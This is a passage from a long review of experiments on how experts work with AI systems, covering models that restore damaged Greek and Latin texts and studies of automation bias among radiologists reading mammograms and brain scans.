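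The list included the right answer for 41 gaps, so in at least five cases Haubold chose a different answer even though the right one was available. He may have given too much weight to his first answer, as Yaniv's advice-takers did, or he may have picked the wrong candidate from the list. He also co-wrote the paper, so his results may not apply to a philologist who has never worked with the model.

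Barbara Graziosi, another co-author, objects more broadly to such contests. In her chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Greek Philology* (2025), which she edited with Battezzato and Haubold, she argues that philology is too varied to reduce to a game with a winner. Researchers can score gap-filling because it is easy to make a fake gap that resembles a real one. Detecting copying mistakes is much harder to score, because scholars often lack the original text and cannot convincingly imitate medieval scribes' errors. The experiments therefore cover the part of a philologist's work that is easiest to measure, and a model could affect the rest quite differently.

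Graziosi also cites the philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro, who held that a conjecture is most trustworthy when several editors reach it independently. This is a good reason to answer before seeing the model's suggestions, as Haubold did. If he wrote down a word and then found it at the top of the model's list, the agreement was some evidence for that word. The students who used Ithaca saw its list before they answered, so their agreement with it was much weaker evidence.

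### Showing parallels instead of answers

Ithaca and Logion gave experts candidate answers. Aeneas, a model for Latin inscriptions that Assael et al. (2025) introduced in *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks*, can also give them similar inscriptions as evidence. It converts each inscription into a list of numbers that reflects its wording, date and place of origin, then searches more than 176,000 inscriptions for those with the most similar numbers. This can find parallels that a search for exact phrases would miss.

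In the experiment, 23 people restored texts from a set of 60 inscriptions, dated them and identified their place of origin. Participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit, according to *AI for the ancient world* (Evans, 2025), a commentary by a historian at Macquarie University. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), they worked first on their own, then with either the parallels alone or the parallels and the model's predictions. They did best with both. Assael et al. report that historians with Aeneas outperformed both historians alone and Aeneas alone on restoration and place of origin. For dating, their abstract gives only the model's own result, an average of 13 years from the accepted date range.

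In principle, a parallel should be less likely to anchor a historian than a proposed word, which she can judge only by how well it fits the gap. A parallel is a real inscription, so she can read it, find out where it came from, and decide whether the resemblance matters. She also has to work out the missing words herself. But the parallels still influence which restorations come to mind, and she may not look for parallels that the search missed.

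Evans writes that predicted text may seem the most exciting feature of Aeneas but "probably has the least practical value for research". He considers it equivalent to a human scholar's speculation and says it can just as easily "lead the unwary to unsafe conclusions". Historians in the experiment did better when they had predictions as well as parallels. This seems to contradict him, but an average gain can hide losses on the gaps where the predictions are wrong. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare the two groups on those gaps alone.

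The historians found the parallels useful as starting points in 90% of cases, and Aeneas raised their confidence in key tasks by 44%. At least some of that added confidence was probably justified, because their accuracy on restoration and place of origin also rose. But the average doesn't show whether confidence rose more on right answers than on wrong ones. If it rose equally on both, the historians became more confident without getting better at judging which of their answers were right.

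There are two reasons to suspect that some of the added confidence was unwarranted. First, the same network produces the parallels and the predictions, so they will often agree even when the prediction is wrong. Historians may mistake this agreement for independent support, as in the illusion of validity that Tversky and Kahneman described. Second, the historians had already worked on each text once, and no comparison group made a second attempt without Aeneas, so extra time alone could have raised both accuracy and confidence.

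One participant said that the parallels "completely changed my perception of the inscription" and made all the difference to restoring and dating it. This is encouraging, but a misleading parallel could seem just as helpful to the person using it.

Reliable probabilities from the model would help historians decide how confident to be in its guesses. If guesses rated at 80% were right about 80% of the time, a historian would know which ones needed more checking. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) acknowledge in *Stoicheia*, a paper on another new model for ancient Greek, that they have not yet provided such probabilities. They report how often Stoicheia is right overall, but not whether an editor can tell which of its predictions to trust.

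### What twenty specialists made of Apollo Restore

Apollo Restore is a language model that researchers at Mistral AI, the Austrian Academy of Sciences and other institutions built to restore Greek papyri, literary texts and inscriptions. Ithaca requires the number of missing letters, which scholars can often work out on stone because masons carved on a regular grid. Missing letters are harder to count on papyrus because scribes could squeeze or stretch their handwriting, so Apollo Restore can work without a letter count.

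McGovern and colleagues asked 20 professional papyrologists, epigraphers and philologists to evaluate Apollo Restore on real gaps. In one test, the specialists chose the best restoration from those by Apollo Restore and an older model, without knowing which model had produced which. On everyday papyri such as receipts and letters, they preferred Apollo Restore in 59.0% of judgements and the older model in 13.8%, with ties in the rest. On inscriptions, they preferred Apollo Restore in 57.6% of judgements and Ithaca in 28.3%.

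In another blind test, McGovern and colleagues had specialists compare the model's first guess with a human editor's published restoration, using only cases where the two differed. For everyday papyri, the specialists preferred the editor's version 55.2% of the time, preferred the model's 16.0% of the time, and rated them equal 20.7% of the time. They therefore rated the model's guess at least as good as the editor's in 36.7% of these cases, though an automatic score would have counted all of those guesses as errors.

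The paper's abstract says that the specialists judged the model at least as good as human restorations in 77% of cases. But they did not judge most of those cases. The model's first guess matched the published restoration 63.0% of the time, and McGovern and colleagues appear to have counted every match as a success:

0.630 + 0.370 × 0.367 ≈ 0.77

A model's restoration can match the editor's and still be wrong. Nobody knows what the lost text said, so the specialists could judge only how plausible a restoration was. The blind tests also do not show whether the specialists would restore texts better with the model's help, because the specialists were comparing finished restorations.

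McGovern and colleagues also tested whether Apollo Restore saves specialists time. Specialists restored excerpts with several gaps each, half with the model and half with only their usual database search. Some had the model for a given excerpt and others did not, so the researchers could compare times on the same excerpt. Unaided specialists took a median of three minutes. With the model, the average time fell by 1.3 minutes per excerpt, but specialists were faster on only 11 of the 20 excerpts. The model apparently saved a lot of time on some excerpts and little or none on others.

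The evidence on quality comes from three examples. In a tax receipt from Berenike, in Roman Egypt, the missing name of the issuer is Germanos, who also signed the receipt. Three of the four specialists working without the model failed to restore the name, while both who used the model succeeded. McGovern and colleagues describe similar results for a village name in an account and a word in a funerary inscription. Across all three, one of eight attempts without the model succeeded, compared with all six attempts with it.

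The effect looks huge, but the model's first guess was right in all three cases. The examples show that busy specialists can overlook a restoration but recognize it when they see it. They don't show what happens when the first guess is wrong, and McGovern and colleagues do not give overall accuracy with and without the model. The experiment therefore supports augmentation, at least on some texts, but cannot establish synergy.

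Two epigraphers assessed 15 of the model's restorations and judged four incorrect or unlikely. They also noticed a bias towards readings more typical of papyri than of inscriptions. In one restoration, for example, a word was read as "bedding" although the inscription was about street paving. An expert who knows about this bias can watch for it. One specialist reported sometimes choosing a restoration other than the model's top-ranked one, so not all participants simply accepted the first suggestion.

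One example of careful checking involves a carbonized philosophical papyrus from Herculaneum, which scholars had recently read by scanning it and unrolling it digitally. For one gap, the model's first guess gave "we are by nature diverse". This was plausible, since forms of the Greek word for "diverse" appear 44 times in the Herculaneum papyri, but the grammar of the passage was awkward, and the editors had mentioned another possible reading of a nearby word. Given that reading, the model proposed "to do as is in our nature", which the editors had also suggested. Images of the papyrus supported the two readings together. The first guess had probably relied on a wrong reading of the nearby word, and discovering this required knowledge of Greek and a look at the papyrus.

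### Specialized models against general ones

General-purpose chatbots can also fill gaps in ancient texts, but in published tests they do much worse than specialized models. McGovern and colleagues gave several models the same 200 gaps of up to 20 letters in everyday papyri, along with the length of each gap. Apollo Restore's first suggestion was right 44.7% of the time, against 15.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3% for GPT-5.1. In *Ithaca Revisited* (2026), Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues found that even Ithaca, by then four years old, substantially outperformed GPT-5, although they gave GPT-5 relevant examples to learn from. AI companies have since released stronger general models, so the gap may have narrowed.

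A model seems to need training on the right texts rather than a specialized design. In *Instruct-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Ancient Greek Papyrology and Epigraphy*, Cullhed (2024) further trained Llama 3.1, a fairly small general model, on restoration and got better results than Ithaca.

Models also restore text more accurately when they are given the length of the gap. Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026), in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, used unpublished legal documents from medieval Bologna, which no model could have memorized. Given the number of missing characters, a version of Aeneas trained on these documents restored 50.7% of gaps with its first guess, and DeepSeek, a general model, restored 26.4%. Without that information, both restored about 24%.

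Specialized models have also improved since the experiments with historians. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland ran Stoicheia, Ithaca and a newer Greek model based on Aeneas on the same 3,000 gaps. Stoicheia's top prediction was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for Ithaca and 64.0% for the Aeneas-based model. Stoicheia alone scored slightly higher than the two students did with Ithaca, though not on the same gaps.

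This could leave experts with less to add. The right answer was among Ithaca's 20 guesses 16.5 percentage points more often than it was the first guess. For Stoicheia, the difference is only 7.2 points. If historians kept 95% of the model's right first guesses and found the answer in 79% of the cases where it was further down the list, they would match the students' score of 71.7% with Ithaca, ten points above the model alone, and score about 76.5% with Stoicheia, only two points above the model alone. To add much more to Stoicheia's results, they would have to reject fewer right first guesses or supply answers that are not on the list.

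Epigraphers publishing a new find can probably expect more errors from the models than in the usual tests, which may leave them more to do. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland also tested the models on six inscriptions that scholars had edited after the models' training data was collected. Stoicheia's accuracy was 64.4% and Ithaca's was 48.4%. The sample was small and the scoring differed somewhat from the other test, but Cullhed had also found lower accuracy on new texts.

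### Stock phrases and unusual text

Accuracy also varied within a single document. The legal documents that Zhang and colleagues studied open with stock phrases, such as an invocation of the Trinity and the date. The trained version of Aeneas restored 68% of gaps in these openings, 50% in the main text, which describes the particular sale or gift, and 41% in the short notes that notaries wrote before drafting the full document. The notes use a more varied vocabulary, but Aeneas also had fewer of them to learn from, so unusual wording may not explain the whole difference. The length of the gap had an even larger effect, with accuracy of 72% for gaps of up to seven characters and 29% for longer ones.

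Experts find stock phrases easier too. Zhang and colleagues note that palaeographers, who study old handwriting, can often restore them with confidence, so the model is most accurate on the text that experts least need help with. But Apollo Restore's specialists complained that it handled formulas inconsistently, and the example of Germanos shows that a model can help with a name if the name appears elsewhere in the document.

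Some of the errors in these documents would also be hard to spot. A palaeographer examined wrong guesses in five of the documents. When the models were given the length of the gap, the palaeographer judged 13% of Aeneas's wrong guesses and 24% of DeepSeek's to be plausible alternatives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores underestimate the models. This is fair if the aim is to give scholars ideas, but experts also have the least reason to reject these plausible errors.

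In one document, the researchers hid the name of a witness's father, Gierard. Aeneas proposed Dominic, Lambert and Rambert, which are all real names of the right length and fit the grammar. A palaeographer who chose one of them would have given the witness the wrong father in a sentence that still read well.

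## When the lost text can never be checked

In the Bologna documents, researchers knew that the witness's father was Gierard because they had hidden the name themselves. When the parchment has a real hole, neither the palaeographer nor anyone evaluating the model knows what the missing text said. Scholars have to judge the restoration by indirect evidence, such as whether earlier editors proposed the same words, similar texts contain them, and they fit the space. But restoration models learn from much of the same evidence, so several apparent confirmations can come from one source.

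### What stands in for an answer

Agreement with earlier editors is the easiest of these to measure. McGovern and colleagues ran Apollo Restore on real gaps that editors had already filled. The editor's text was among the model's twenty guesses 74.7% of the time for inscriptions and 73.7% for literary papyri. When the researchers instead hid up to ten surviving letters, the original was among the twenty guesses only 61.0% and 54.6% of the time. The model matched editors' guesses more often than it recovered the original text.

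This doesn't mean real gaps are easier. Editors tend to fill a gap only when they feel fairly sure, and most of their restorations are one to three letters long. Editors also rely on common phrases, as the model does. Where a scribe wrote something unusual, the editor and the model may make the same mistake, and the match would count as a success in the test. The specialists' blind comparison of the model with editors would not reveal such shared mistakes, because it included only cases where the two disagreed. For inscriptions, the specialists rated the model's version at least as good as the editor's in 36.5% of those cases, almost the same share as for everyday papyri.

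Dates raise the same difficulty. Historians have long debated when the emperor Augustus composed the *Res Gestae*, his account of his own achievements. The Art Newspaper (2025) reported that Aeneas had successfully dated it, in line with the dates historians propose. But Aeneas learned dating from historians' work, so the match is weak evidence that the dates are right.

The size of a gap is not fully objective either, because epigraphers estimate the number of missing letters partly from grammar and syntax, as Assael and colleagues note. An editor who expects a certain phrase may settle on a length that suits it, and a model given that length is then more likely to propose the phrase. Estimates can also be far off. In an inscription from Messene, Apollo Restore filled one gap with two categories of athletic or other competition that the first edition lacked, which made the gap longer than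 its editors had thought. A new edition in 2012 had reached the same conclusion, which is encouraging if the model had not learned from it.

### A test on an undamaged altar

Researchers can avoid the problem by demonstrating a model on an inscription whose text is complete. Assael et al. did this for Aeneas with an altar from Mainz. In a blog post, *The emperor’s new clothes* (2025), the archaeologist Duncan B. Campbell argued that the example shows very little.

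The altar names the consuls of the year, which dates it to AD 211. Aeneas estimated 214. The closest parallel it found was an altar of AD 197 from the same area, but the two share whole phrases, so a student could have found it with an ordinary search. To test restoration, the researchers removed the words *loci pro* from a dedication to the guardian "of this place, for" the health of the soldier and his family. Campbell searched a database for the next word, *salute*, and found *pro* in front of it in 2,920 of 2,976 cases, which left only the short word *loci* to guess. Aeneas's first suggestion omitted *loci*, and its second was correct.

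Some of this criticism misses the purpose of the example. Researchers can check an answer only if they already know it, so they needed an undamaged stone with a secure date. Google DeepMind says Aeneas can fill gaps of unknown length. If it worked that way here, it had to predict whether a word was missing at all, while Campbell could see from the layout that three or four letters belonged there. A historian with the list and a photograph would probably have picked the second suggestion. One altar is also weak evidence of overall accuracy, and the experiment with 23 participants is much better.

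Still, Campbell is right that the altar does not show Aeneas is useful. Specialists can restore stock dedications without help, and the fair comparison is between Aeneas and a student with a database. Aeneas's date for the altar would also be more impressive if it had produced it without the consuls' names.

### A disputed vowel from Herculaneum

Apollo Restore was tested on a real gap in the carbonized roll P.Herc. 1667. Scholars first read the roll in 2026, after McGovern and colleagues had compiled the training data, so the model could not have memorized the edition. The gap falls between the letters *po* and *ōs*, and the editors had suggested both *ponērōs* ("base") and *poiein hōs* ("to do as").

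The model's switch from *poikilōs* ("diverse") to *poiein hōs* depended on one vowel earlier in the sentence. The editors had printed *ta* there but mentioned *to* as a possible reading. Images of the papyrus supported the combination of *to* and *poiein hōs*.

McGovern and colleagues say that the model "improves the published reading" of the roll. This is a little generous, since the editors had already suggested both the vowel and the missing words. The model helped to show that the two belonged together. But the images make this better evidence than agreement with an editor, because the model had not used them. The example also shows how an editor's mistake can spread, since anyone who gave the model the printed text would have received the same plausible but probably wrong phrase at the top of the list.

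### History from square brackets

Editors put restored letters in square brackets to distinguish them from surviving ones. Historians call the mistake of treating such a restoration as evidence "history from square brackets." Suppose an editor restores a general's name in a damaged decree. A historian then cites the decree to show that the general was in Athens that year, and another editor uses the historian's account to restore the same name on another stone. The second restoration appears to support the first, although the name survives on neither stone.

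Models can make this harder to notice. Assael and colleagues kept editors' restorations in Ithaca's training texts to provide more text to learn from. McGovern and colleagues also filled in existing restorations before hiding other stretches for Apollo Restore to predict. Careful epigraphers can give a parallel less weight when they see that it is itself in brackets, but a model can't do this if it receives the restored letters as ordinary text.

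Assael and colleagues reply that this would be circular only if Ithaca were meant to give a single, objectively true answer, but it offers hypotheses for scholars to evaluate. The restorations in its training data are themselves hypotheses that experts found acceptable, so they are examples of what Ithaca is supposed to produce. They add that, in dating, Ithaca is "no more or less circular in its reasoning than any other scholar".

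Assael and colleagues also have evidence that Ithaca does not simply repeat its sources. By a traditional rule, Athenian public documents with an old form of the letter sigma had to be earlier than 446/5 BC. They removed a group of disputed decrees from the training data, trained Ithaca on the rest and used it to date the decrees. Its average estimate was 421 BC. Its estimates were about five years from the dates in recent scholarship, while the traditional dates were about 27 years from them. The recent dates are also scholarly judgements, but Ithaca's estimates differed from the dates its own source gave for these decrees.

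Calling the model's guess a hypothesis helps only if the epigrapher weighs the candidates and gives reasons for her choice, and if the people who use it later still know that it is a hypothesis. If she accepts the first candidate, her edition contains the model's guess in brackets, a database copies it, and the next model may learn from it without the brackets. Ithaca's first guess was right only about half the time on newly edited inscriptions, so this could spread a lot of false text.

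Even Assael and colleagues did not keep to this distinction. They define square-bracket history as treating a restoration as "ground truth", but they used a published edition as "ground truths" when they scored Ithaca on the Athenian decree. The 45 "mistakes" they counted are disagreements with two modern editors. They needed some standard for the comparison, but a reader could easily mistake the count for the number of times Ithaca was wrong.

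In the volume edited by Battezzato and colleagues, Graziosi describes a "vicious circle" in which texts restored by AI train the next AI, making the historical record falser and more banal. Labeling the restorations would help, but only if the people who prepare training data for later models use the labels. McGovern and colleagues recommend marking generated restorations as machine-proposed, and Battezzato wonders whether editors should credit them to "Computator" in the notes where they normally name the scholar behind each conjecture.

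### A slip that became a word

An error can also enter the record without any brackets. The standard modern edition of a poem by Michael Psellus twice prints φιλάτη (*philatē*) where we would expect φιλτάτη (*philtatē*), "dearest". A large digital library of Greek copied the edition, and its lexicon listed *philatē* as a rare Byzantine form, based on these two passages and one in another author, which was also an error. A reader who doubted the edition could look the word up and find apparent confirmation in a lexicon that had taken the word from that edition.

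Logion flagged both passages and suggested the ordinary form. Graziosi and her colleagues then checked two of the three manuscripts behind the edition, and both had *philtatē*. They did not have access to the third. The rare form was apparently a modern editor's slip.

Logion could find the error because it favours likely forms, whether or not they agree with the lexicon, but the manuscripts settled the question. Without them, scholars would have had only a statistical preference to weigh against a dictionary entry.

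### When the harder reading is right

Editors have good reason to distrust likely words. When manuscripts disagree, editors follow a long-standing rule of preferring the harder reading, because copyists tend to replace difficult words with familiar ones. A model that favours familiar words can make the same change. Battezzato points out that editors also follow an opposing rule, which is to check whether a reading fits the author's usual style. Editors considering Logion's suggestions must decide which rule matters more in a given passage.

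The harder-reading rule could have protected *philatē*, which looked like the kind of rare form that copyists remove. Graziosi cites the philologist Martin West, who distinguished a more difficult reading from one that is merely less likely. That distinction is sensible but takes judgement to apply, and the lexicon had made an impossible form look acceptable.

Another of Logion's suggestions is harder to settle. In a poem attributed to Psellus, a man describes a beating in a crowded church and says that he got away "wailing at home", although he has not left the church yet. Logion changed one letter, turning οἴκοι ("at home") into οἴμοι ("alas"). This time the manuscripts do say "at home", but Graziosi still finds the change convincing. Logion may have restored the harder reading, since the two letters look alike in some handwriting and a copyist might have replaced "alas", a more elevated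 word, with "at home".

She also found a similar use of "alas" in a poem about a fire in Constantinople in 1197. But she notes that this passage may have influenced Logion's suggestion, and nobody can tell whether it did. If it did, citing the poem as support would count the same evidence twice.

The rule doesn't help when the text is missing, because there are no rival readings to compare. If the lost word was rare, a model will probably rank a common one above it. Ancient scholars listed the words that Homer used only once, and a model has little chance of proposing such a word if it occurs only in the gap. Ithaca can spell out words letter by letter, but its word list contains only words that appear more than ten times in its source.

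Context can push a model towards unusual forms. The old-fashioned style of a fragmentary verse epitaph led Apollo Restore to rank an epic form first, although the specialists thought that form unlikely there. But one of them noticed that the model did not always follow a document's own spelling of a word. Small peculiarities like this are easy to lose, and historians may never know they were there.

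### Agreement among scholars who share a model

Simple arithmetic supports Timpanaro's view that a conjecture is most trustworthy when scholars reach it independently. Suppose each editor has a 60% chance of restoring a word correctly and a 10% chance of choosing each of four tempting wrong words. Two independent editors will agree on the right word 36% of the time and on a wrong one 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When three independent editors all agree, they are right 98% of the time.

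If three editors all accept the first guess of a model with 60% accuracy, they will always agree, and they will be right 60% of the time. A reader who sees the same restoration in three editions might reasonably be almost certain of it, even though the second and third editions add no evidence. Scholars also lose the disagreement that would have shown them which passages needed more work.

Editors are never fully independent of one another, since they share teachers, handbooks and databases. Using several models may not add much independence either. Apollo Restore was trained on inscriptions from the same collection as Ithaca, so both can repeat the same editor's error.

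A model can still add something if scholars have formed their own views first, because its biases differ from theirs. Haubold gives an example from another work by Psellus, where the edition has *eipoi moi* ("he would say to me"). Logion suggested *eipoimi* ("I would say"), which fits the argument and which Psellus uses elsewhere. Readers of printed Greek find it hard to question the word divisions, but Logion does not depend on them.

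In another poem, two philosophers are present when a king asks a question, and the edition has a plural verb for the reply. Logion suggested the singular without any information about variant readings. One manuscript does have the singular, and in the major prose versions of the story only one of the philosophers answers. The manuscript is the kind of support Timpanaro wanted, because its copyist and Logion arrived at the same word independently.

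## Radiologists who are shown right and wrong suggestions

Nobody can count how often wrong suggestions have misled editors of lost texts, but counting is easier in radiology because a biopsy or later scan often shows whether the patient had the disease. Most of the AI systems tested with radiologists classify images, assign risk scores or mark suspicious spots rather than generate missing content. But these experiments are still the clearest tests so far of how wrong advice affects experts, because researchers can choose which suggestions are wrong and see how radiologists respond.

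### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from no sign of a lesion to almost certain cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers simulated the AI, so they controlled its mistakes. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

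| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Projected score, 30% of suggestions wrong | Projected score, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still got fewer than half of the mammograms right. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society.

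Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with unaided reading. Inexperienced radiologists scored 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. If they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. If they would have rated 75% correctly, right suggestions raised it by only 5 points and wrong ones lowered it by 55. Some of the gap could also come from the mammograms, if the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder.

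But difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result. Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far the radiologists leaned towards a suggested category that was too high. Inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The table's projected scores come from the formula for a pair's accuracy and assume that the radiologists would behave the same way whatever the system's error rate. Very experienced radiologists would score about 71% with a system that is wrong 30% of the time, just above the system's own 70%. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they would score about 80%, which is 15 points below the system alone. They would outperform the system only if its accuracy was below about 72%. For inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 49%.

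Even the very experienced radiologists disagreed with the suggestion on 18% of the mammograms where it was right. Some of these disagreements may be reasonable because the image was borderline. Radiologists would probably accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, if they saw an error only once in 20 suggestions. Still, in the experiment that people usually cite for automation bias, experts also did not follow a good deal of correct advice.

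### False alarms on brain scans

The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues has a baseline, which Dratsch's experiment lacks. False marks on harmless vessels influenced the three least experienced radiologists but not the three most experienced. The three with intermediate experience went from 18 clear "normal" ratings out of 30 to 14, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The false marks also led the least experienced radiologists to recommend more follow-up MRI scans, for 21 of the falsely marked vessels compared with 9 when they saw the same vessels without marks. They did not recommend more catheter examinations, which are riskier, so the main harm would have been extra scans and worry.

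Average specificity across all nine radiologists was 79% both with and without the software, because the two more experienced groups improved slightly while the novices got worse. A hospital that checked only this average might conclude that false alarms did no harm.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A radiologist who orders a scan for these reasons has judged the image correctly and is not anchored by the AI, so better training in spotting the software's errors would not change her decision.

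Many of the radiologists also trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The study included no cases where the software missed an aneurysm, so it could not show whether they were right not to worry.

### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms on their own. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial software that marked suspicious regions and scored each out of 100. The researchers picked the mammograms so that the software had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

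Where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Because the same people read the same images both times, this 32-point fall is a direct estimate of the harm from anchoring. It is large for such experienced readers, and it happened because the software left the cancer unmarked, as when the monitoring aid missed events in Skitka's experiment.

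Surprisingly, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 normal mammograms that the software had falsely marked. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, suggests why. The software put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. When reading it without the software, six of the ten readers wrongly recommended recall, but only two did with the software. A researcher would count those marks as false alarms, but a reader who already suspects something may find a score of 10 reassuring.

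Both changes therefore mean that, with the software, the readers became less ready to call a woman back for tests. By a rough calculation using the bell curve, raising their threshold enough to take specificity from 21% to 39% would by itself have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers to about 51%. Sensitivity fell to 39%, so the missing marks probably did some further harm. The calculation uses medians from two different sets of images, so the split between the effect of the threshold and that of the missing marks is only approximate.

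The readers also moved their eyes slightly less on the missed cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it. In an earlier eye-tracking study, which RSNA reported in 2025, twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at the regions that contained real lesions. Marks seem to direct readers' attention, which helps when the marks are in the right place.

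Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib's readers had little practice with the software. More practice might teach them which cancers it tends to miss, but also that it rarely misses any.

### Drifting towards the AI's threshold

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar shift at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. They used old screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists followed the usual Swedish procedure, in which two people read each mammogram and discuss any that either flags. They did this first without AI, then with it at least six weeks later.

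| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women cleared | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 74% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 80% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82% |

On both measures, the radiologists' results with AI fell between their unaided results and the AI's own. If every error counts equally, this is augmentation without synergy, meaning that the radiologists did better with the AI than without it, though not better than the AI alone. But missing a cancer is usually worse than calling back a healthy woman, and the AI made the radiologists worse at finding cancers. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it.

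The radiologists were influenced mostly in one direction, changing their minds from "suspicious" to "normal" 168 times and from "normal" to "suspicious" only six times. In about a third of the changes to "normal", they dismissed a real cancer. They were more likely to change their minds when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, and hardly ever did so when they had rated a lesion as almost certainly malignant.

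Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the unusual mix of patients explains part of this. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, but half of the women in this study did. The radiologists were not told this, but they seem to have noticed, and became much quicker to flag anything odd. The readers who first assessed the same mammograms in a normal screening programme had recalled 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In an earlier study, researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, so its suggestions moved these radiologists back towards that specificity.

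The AI also raised the radiologists' discrimination (*d*′) from about 1.3 to 1.75. The AI alone reached about 2.25. The radiologists did not have the earlier images or patient history that the original readers had, which probably lowered their unaided score.

### Does experience protect?

The experiment closest to generated text comes from Turkey. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Twenty trainee radiologists read the cases as text, each with a line giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. For any given case, half the trainees saw a sensible estimate and the other half saw one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

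Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later, 77.3% of the time with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Trainees in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly 90.7% of the time with a sensible estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

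The junior trainees were somewhat aware when the AI's estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in it fell from 4 out of 5 when it was sensible to 3 when it was wrong, while the senior trainees' fell from 5 to 1. So part of the juniors' problem was that they noticed the conflict but didn't know what to do about it, like the museum visitors who could not read the Spanish message. As in Dratsch's experiment, nobody read the cases without an AI estimate, so the gap combines the help from good estimates with the harm from bad ones.

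Oddly, trainees with four or five years of training resisted bad advice almost completely, while Dratsch's radiologists, with more than 15 years' experience, did not. The difference is probably due to the task. A written case states what the scan shows, so anyone who knows the rules can see that an estimate of 20% does not fit a description of an obvious tumour. With a real mammogram, the radiologist first has to decide what the image shows, and a suggestion can influence that decision.

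These experiments suggest that experience protects radiologists well against a false mark on something they can examine, and against advice that contradicts clearly stated facts. It protects them only partly when the advice concerns an ambiguous image, and it may protect them little when the AI fails to mark something, as happened with Taib's readers. The groups are small, with three radiologists at each level in the aneurysm study and ten trainees at each level in the Turkish one. People who stay in a specialty for 15 years may also differ from novices in ways unrelated to practice.

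Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. They found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI assistance helped or hurt. This is consistent with the other experiments, because experienced radiologists may reject more wrong advice but also have less to gain from right advice, and these effects can cancel out overall.

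There is some evidence on the other side. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists. If so, the less specialized readers had more to gain, at least on that task. A manager deciding which of her radiologists should use an AI system will probably have to measure how much it helps each of them, because she can't judge that from their CVs.

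Radiologists also cannot always tell whether the AI has made them look again or only reassured them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and gave reasons for any change. When they changed the category, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, which made them surer without their finding anything new in the image.

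### Radiologists who underuse good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their experiment, showing professional radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their performance did improve when they received contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have.

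Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, much as Yaniv's students did with advice from one another. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own impression as independent evidence, although both partly depend on the same image.

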